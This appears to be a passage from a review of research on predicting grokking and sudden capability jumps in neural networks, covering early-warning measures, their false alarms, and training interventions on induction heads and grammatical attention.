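| Prime p | Answers listed as successive powers | Answers listed in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2,850 steps before grokking | 105 steps after |
| 97 | 1,745 steps before | 789 steps after |
| 113 | 890 steps before | 1,511 steps after |

Part of the difference comes from the fixed threshold, because even untrained networks score higher when the answers are listed in powers order. But when Sivasankar instead required the same rise from each starting level, the powers order still gave the earliest date in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime. A measure may change late, or never, because it tests for the wrong pattern.

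Two studies can also report different timings because they date different parts of the same process. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), which tests whether a network's internal structure has settled by the time it groks, found that the embedding compressed about 20,000 steps after the jump. Mehendale and Chopra found a lag of 900 steps, but they timed the steepest fall in another weight table, so the two results do not contradict each other.

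### Whether restricted and excluded loss give advance warning

In the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, restricted loss began to fall thousands of epochs before the jump. Lin and Wang tested whether the same would happen when a network learns to tell if two numbers have the same parity. This task suits the test because the correct pattern is known before training. The right answers form a checkerboard when all 48 × 48 pairs of numbers are laid out in a grid. To compute restricted loss, Lin and Wang kept only the checkerboard part and the overall average of the network's outputs, and measured the loss on unseen pairs. To compute excluded loss, they removed the checkerboard part and measured the loss on the training pairs.

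In the four runs they examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau. It led the ordinary test loss by about 50 epochs, which is only about two measurements, since they measured every 25 epochs at that stage. Excluded loss fell until near the transition, then rose. The checkerboard pattern was nearly absent from the network's last hidden layer until about the same time. The distance the weights had moved since the start, which had revealed hidden progress on sparse parity, levelled off early.

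Restricted and excluded loss therefore do not always give useful warning, even if the researcher knows exactly what to look for. On this task, the network's response to short changes in weight decay became orderly much earlier, about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. But that response could not provide a warning during a single run, because Lin and Wang mapped it for one network by training 3,310 altered copies and waiting to see when each of them generalised.

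### The bifurcation indicator

A measure that needs neither the answers nor a known circuit would be more widely useful. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes one based on how activations form clusters. It fits a set of equally wide, bell-shaped clusters to the activations without affecting the network's training. The precision β is 1 divided by the variance of each cluster, so narrow clusters have a high precision. The critical precision βc is 1 divided by the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. The indicator is therefore

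β/βc = (largest variance of the activations) / (variance of each cluster).

If the ratio is below 1, the clusters are wider than the spread of the activations, and the best fit places them all at the same centre. If the ratio is above 1, this arrangement is unstable, and any small separation between the clusters tends to grow. Mathematicians call this split a bifurcation. For example, if the largest variance is 4 and each cluster has a variance of 1, the ratio is 4 and the clusters can separate.

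Yang tested the indicator on modular addition, with three seeds for each setting. For addition modulo 97, the table compares the step at which the ratio passed 1 with the step at which test accuracy passed 50%.

| Setting | Ratio passes 1 | Network groks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 1.0 | step 37 | step 8,900 |
| Weight decay 0.3 | step 36 | step 38,150 |
| 50% of all pairs for training instead of 30% | step 54 | step 1,250 |
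| No weight decay | step 36 | not within 50,000 steps |

In Yang's view, the early crossing makes the network able to generalise, and weight decay determines how long it takes to do so. A longer set of runs supports the second claim, since halving the weight decay made the wait roughly 2.3 times as long. But the crossing came at almost the same step however long the wait was, and it also occurred in all three networks that never grokked. It came before memorisation, which took about 250 steps. Any forecast of when the network will generalise therefore comes from the weight decay, which the researcher chose. The indicator shows that activations have spread out enough to form clusters, but it doesn't show that the clusters match the right answers.

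Yang also tried the indicator as an early sign of trouble in networks that learn from unlabelled images. In two altered runs, it diverged from the normal run about eight epochs before accuracy did. One altered run ended with lower accuracy than the normal run and the other with higher, so the divergence did not show whether accuracy would end up higher or lower. Yang ran each setting only once and chose the thresholds after seeing the results.

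### The local learning coefficient

Another approach asks how many ways there are to change a network's weights without making the loss much worse. For a network at a minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight w and a loss of w², making ε 100 times smaller makes the range of acceptable weights 10 times narrower, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the range becomes only about 3.2 times narrower, so λ is 1/4. A weight that does not affect the loss at all adds nothing to λ. A low coefficient thus means that many changes to the weights hardly matter, and in this sense the solution is simpler. In practice, researchers estimate λ by letting the weights wander randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises.

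*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the coefficient in a language model with about 3 million weights. It divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing on a logarithmic time scale. The model learned which tokens tend to follow each other in the first stage and common longer sequences in the second. In the third and fourth, it formed an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences by predicting "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Training with other random seeds gave similar stages. The stages coincided with changes in what the model could do, so the coefficient helps to date these changes but may not give advance warning of them.

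In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) applied the coefficient to grokking. They trained small networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 seeds and estimated λ from the training data alone. On average, λ rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on unseen data jumped. This fits their theory that the network moves from a complicated memorising solution to a simpler general one. The peak came before the transition, but so did the peak in a more ordinary measure of the curvature of the loss. A peak can also be recognised only once the curve has started to fall, which would shorten any warning it gave.

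### Counting false alarms

Measures that seem to predict grokking often also change in networks that never grok. Mehendale and Chopra measured how closely the embedding matches a few regular waves, as the trigonometric method for modular addition requires. The match improved before the onset of grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also improved in all seven that did not. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a critical value for a related measure of internal simplicity, but reports that the measure fell well below this value in a simpler network that never grokked.

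An average lead time can also hide missed warnings. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports a median lead of 1,068 steps, but this counts only the alarms classed as correct. Counting every alarm in networks that grokked lowers the median to 574 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule raised no alarms in 16 runs, so it missed all five networks that grokked, though it also gave no false alarms for the other 11.

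Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, therefore scored forecasts on both lead time and false alarms. For the main experiment, Howe trained 30 small transformers, differing only in seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages and recorded when each became good at continuing repeated text. The induction circuit needs a previous-token head, a part of the network that carries information from each token to the next position. Howe raised an alarm when a measure of this head's activity reached a fixed threshold.

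The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the network became good at copying, or about 15% of the training before that point. A threshold on the training loss was equally good at ranking the networks by when they learned to copy, with a correlation of 0.977 for both, but it gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe tested for false alarms by training ten networks on text without repetition, which gave them no chance to learn copying. The previous-token head did not form in any of them. Howe then designed a second language in which knowing the previous token helps with ordinary prediction. The head formed in all ten networks trained on that language without repetition, so all ten alarms were false. Howe eliminated these false alarms by counting the head as a warning only when the network's answers also showed some early sign of copying. The median warning was still 1,900 steps.

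| Alarm | Typical warning | False alarms in networks without the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation indicator, modular addition modulo 97, weight decay 1.0 | about 8,900 steps | 3 of 3, all without weight decay |
| Regular waves in the embedding, modular addition | varies | 7 of 7 |
| Previous-token head, first language | 975 steps | 0 of 10 |
| Previous-token head and early copying, second language | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 |

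Howe also fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tried it on new networks. The rule predicted that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was right for all 10 wider networks and for 9 of 10 networks trained on a different language, but halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and copying. Howe then noticed that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the jump, so multiplying the alarm's step number by 1.19 gives an estimate of when the jump will come. A range based on this new rule contained the jump for all five new networks trained at another learning rate.

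In Howe's earlier work on grokking, an alarm that needed no knowledge of the circuit did much worse. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new networks and had mostly been detecting changes the experimenter had made to training. The successful forecasts depended on knowing which part of the circuit forms first, and Howe notes that nobody knows this for most abilities of concern.

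## Whether blocking the suspected concept removes the jump

A change that comes before a jump doesn't necessarily cause it. Howe's previous-token heads, for example, also formed in networks that never learned to copy. A stronger test is to prevent the suspected concept from forming during training, or supply it in advance, and see whether the jump disappears or moves.

Disabling part of a finished network is easier, but Barez and colleagues point out that it shows only whether the finished network needs the part, not whether the part's formation caused the ability to develop. Even evidence of need can be misleading, because removing a part that has lost its function may still do damage if the rest of the network has adapted closely to it. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) compare such parts to the human tailbone.

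Interventions during training usually change more than their target. For example, Mehendale and Chopra's rank caps seemed to speed up grokking, but a control showed that the cap was not the reason.

### Suppressing grammatical attention

Chen and colleagues intervened in the training of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT's attention heads move information between words. For each word, a head assigns weights to the words in the text and takes most of its information from those with the most weight. Some heads come to specialise in grammatical links. In "The old dog chased two cats", one head might give "old" the most weight for "dog", while another might give "chased" the most weight for "cats". Chen and colleagues measured this specialisation by checking how often the best heads gave the most weight to a word's grammatical partner.

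In three runs with different seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The measure of attention structure rose sharply as the drop began and then levelled off. While the loss was still falling, the model's score on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, began to rise quickly. BLiMP tests whether the model gives the correct sentence in a pair of similar sentences a higher probability than the incorrect one. Two sudden changes therefore happened during a single drop in the loss, first in the network's attention and then in its grammar score.

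To find out whether the first change caused the second, the researchers added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Attention structure | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
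| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither of the two sudden changes clearly appeared. Instead, the loss began a different drop at around step 6,000. The network had found another strategy, which worked better than the usual one for a while but worse in the end.

The experiment is good evidence that the usual drop depends on the attention structure. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong. Guessing scores 50% on BLiMP, and the network with the structure suppressed still scored 17 points above that, compared with 24 for the ordinary network. They acknowledge that the model eventually represents some of the grammar in other ways. Encouraging the structure also left the BLiMP score unchanged.

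The penalty may also block more than a concept. Attending to "chased" helps a model fill the gap in "chased two ___" whether or not it has learned the concept of a grammatical object, so penalising that link also withholds useful information. A control that penalised attention to equally close words without a grammatical link would help separate the effect of losing this information from the effect of blocking the concept.

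The effect of suppression depended on when it ended. Stopping after 3,000 steps made the structure form sooner and gave a slightly better model, although the advantage faded with longer training. After much longer suppression, the spike in attention structure never appeared. Lifting the penalty during the alternative drop produced the worst models.

### Moving the bump in the loss

The best-known jump in language models is a small bump in the loss that appears as they learn to copy from earlier text. For example, if a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later contains "Ms" again, the model learns to predict "Okafor" next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced the bump to the induction circuit, which needs two attention heads in different layers.

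1. The previous-token head marks "Okafor" with the information that "Ms" came before it.
2. At the second "Ms", the induction head searches for a word with that mark, finds "Okafor" and makes it more probable as the next word.

The same steps work for any pair of words, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so the circuit follows a rule.

In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the loss briefly fell faster. The models also became much better at using context. The gap between their loss on the 50th and the 500th token of a text grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there.

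The models' new mistakes also suggest that they were copying earlier text. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs Dursley" had come before. A general improvement in predicting language would not explain why they became worse at "Mrs Potter".

A model with one layer can't form this circuit, because the induction head has to read what the previous-token head wrote. Olsson and colleagues therefore built the first step into the network. Each token has a key, a label by which attention heads find it, and they mixed every key with the one before:

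new key of token j = s · (key of token j) + (1 − s) · (key of token j − 1)

The model learns s, a value between 0 and 1, during training. A head that searches for "Ms" can now find "Okafor" directly. With this change, one-layer models suddenly learned to use context, which they never did without it, and deeper models learned to do so earlier.

This makes a coincidence unlikely. Olsson and colleagues worried that the bump might reflect a broader ability to combine layers, which produces induction heads among other things. That ability can't explain the jump in a one-layer model, which has no layers to combine. But the mixed keys would help with anything that depends on the previous token, so the experiment doesn't show that copying in particular causes the jump.

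Olsson and colleagues also suggested, more tentatively, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning everything a model learns from its input text without any change to its weights. To test this, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with a billion weights each. To avoid rewarding one of them for copying, they left out of its loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, such as the second "Okafor". This excluded 31.7% of all tokens.

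In the altered model, the sudden improvement in the use of context disappeared. At step 5,000, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model, for which the researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the altered model's poor copying was not due to having fewer tokens to learn from.

The altered model still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the text, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". It averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired this ability at about the same time.

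The jump marks when copying develops, and the broader ability can develop without it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) had earlier suggested a closer link, because some of the induction heads that Pythia models form at about step 1,000 seem to turn into function-vector heads, which appear around step 16,000. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads, which matter more than induction heads for tasks like the one about capitals, also developed in the altered model. Some weaker induction heads remained in that model, so the experiment doesn't prove that the broader ability needs none. The main comparison also used a single seed.

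### Gradual parts and a sudden result

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for gradual changes behind the sudden appearance of the induction circuit in a small transformer. The network received two pictures with random labels, then one of the pictures again, and had to give the matching label. At first it split its guesses between the two labels, so its accuracy was 50%. After a long plateau, accuracy jumped to almost 100%.

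Several heads in the second layer gradually became induction heads, and their effects added up. The strongest one could solve 98% of cases alone, and the other seven could do about as well without it. Barez and colleagues attribute the sharp transition to this combined effect. But a network with only one working head in that layer still had a sudden jump, though later, so the combined effect can't be the whole explanation.

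Singh and colleagues studied the parts of a single circuit. One part passes on information from the previous token, a second finds the match, and a third copies the label to the output. The researchers fixed some of these parts in their finished state from the first step of training. When only the copying part was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start. When only the matching part was left, learning was also much smoother.

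The reason is the same as in deep linear networks, but with three strengths multiplied together instead of two. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose the circuit works when their product is 1. With a simple loss, training changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc · (1 − abc),

and likewise for b and c. If all three start at 0.01, the product needs about 98 time units to reach 0.1 and only 2 more to reach 0.9. If b and c equal 1 from the beginning, the equation becomes da/dt = 1 − a. There is no plateau, and a reaches 0.9 after 2.3 units.

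The same method can show which part is delaying the jump. Adding more kinds of picture delayed only the matching part, and adding more possible labels delayed only the copying part. Each change delayed the jump, but the loss curve would not have shown which part was responsible.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) predicted how long the plateau lasts. Their sequences came from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it. During the plateau, the network predicts from how common each symbol has been so far. It then abruptly starts predicting from what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which requires an induction head.

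In a simplified version of the network, two quantities drive the change: δ, the attention to the previous symbol, and β, the strength of the matching. Both start near zero. Slight regularities in the sequences push both of them upward, at rates that depend on the sequence length N:

dβ/dt ∝ (ln N)/N and dδ/dt ∝ 1/N.

They grow steadily until they are around 1, when the loss drops sharply. The faster-growing one, β, determines how long the wait before the drop is, so the wait is proportional to N/ln N. Going from 256 symbols to 1,024 should make the wait 3.2 times as long.

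Experiments confirmed this scaling in the simplified network and in a nearly standard transformer, though it did not fully hold with more advanced training methods. Another experiment tested the cause by resampling the second-to-last symbol of each sequence, which removes the regularity that pushes δ upward. δ then grew with the square of time rather than linearly, as the theory predicted.

Other interventions also indicate that the jump needs no special trigger. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer to 19 quantities, three of which make up the induction head. Training only those three produced almost the same drop in loss, slightly earlier. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), induction heads continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples during the period when the heads normally emerge.

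### Finding the right inputs

An intervention can also help show what a network is slow to learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a task with 16 random bits followed by 16 answers. Each answer is the sparse parity of three of the bits, written here as 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. A hidden matrix has one row for each answer, which marks the three bits used. If a row marks bits 2, 5 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0.

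The loss of a one-layer transformer fell in a series of jumps. At each jump, the network learned one row and its loss on one of the 16 answers dropped. For one jump, the researchers showed that two attention heads moved their weight from all the bits to the three that mattered. With another seed, the network learned the rows in a different order and at different times.

The researchers then used an intervention that Gopalani and Hu had proposed to raise the network's attention to the right bits from the start of training. The network still had to learn what to do with those bits, but it learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

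The result was even clearer in a second task, which used rows of coloured cells. One of 256 tables determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours, and the network has to infer the table from earlier rows. Longer rows made the plateau longer, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers directed attention to the three relevant cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

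In these tasks, the delay came from learning which inputs matter, not from learning the rule to apply to them. Two further results support this. Changing the number of tables or colours made the rule more complicated but did not change the plateau's length. And when the parity task had 32 bits, the networks learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on just one bit or on all 32. The parity of all 32 bits is the longest version of the rule, but every bit matters, so attention that starts out evenly spread is already correct.

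At each jump, the network learns which three bits determine one particular answer. If parity is the abstract concept, the network doesn't acquire it 16 times, but someone who saw only the curve could easily mistake these discoveries for a series of new concepts.

But the hint makes the problem much easier, so the experiment doesn't show that a network normally finds the inputs first and learns the rule afterwards. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied a task in which each group of earlier positions has its own rule. Their networks also learned in stages, but in each stage they learned which positions to attend to and what rule to apply to them at the same time.

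Their results also suggest why the order depended on the seed in the parity task. The networks learned the group of positions with the most influence on the answer first, but when all groups had equal influence, small random differences decided which came first. The rows of the hidden matrix are all equally useful, so their order can depend more on chance.

Chance also affects the timing in language models. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each size. In one test, the models had to continue "1 … 9 1 … 8" with "9". Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and the others learned it at widely different times. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million weights, learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into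 the one before it recovered most of the improvement. These tests used single prompts and simple skills, so it is unclear whether more demanding abilities work the same way.

### When a blocked network takes another route

If a network still gives the right answers after researchers block a concept, it may never have needed the concept, or it may have found a substitute. When Singh and colleagues left only one head in the second layer, the network learned the task whichever head they kept. Blocking the strongest head therefore shows little about whether the network needs an induction head, because another head can take its place.

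Heads can even replace each other without any intervention. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads through the training of three language models with about a billion weights each. In one of them, OLMoE, the two heads that were strongest when the circuit formed had almost entirely stopped acting as induction heads by the end of training. A researcher who chose heads from the finished model and blocked them from the start of training could therefore miss the ones responsible for the original jump.

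A substitute can also follow a different rule. In the experiments on Markov chains, a network could memorise the chains in its training data and recognise which one it was seeing, or it could learn the general method with an induction head. It memorised when there were fewer than about 94 chains and learned the general method when there were more. Near 94, the outcome depended on the random seed, with some networks forming an induction head early, others still having none after 50,000 steps, and few cases in between.

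Gibson and colleagues then made the network learn more slowly to attend to the previous symbol, without changing what it could compute. It then needed roughly twice as many chains to learn the general method instead of memorising. With 130 chains, for example, an ordinary network should learn the general method, while a slowed one should memorise. Both would predict familiar chains well, so only a test on sequences from new chains would show that the slowed network lacks the concept.
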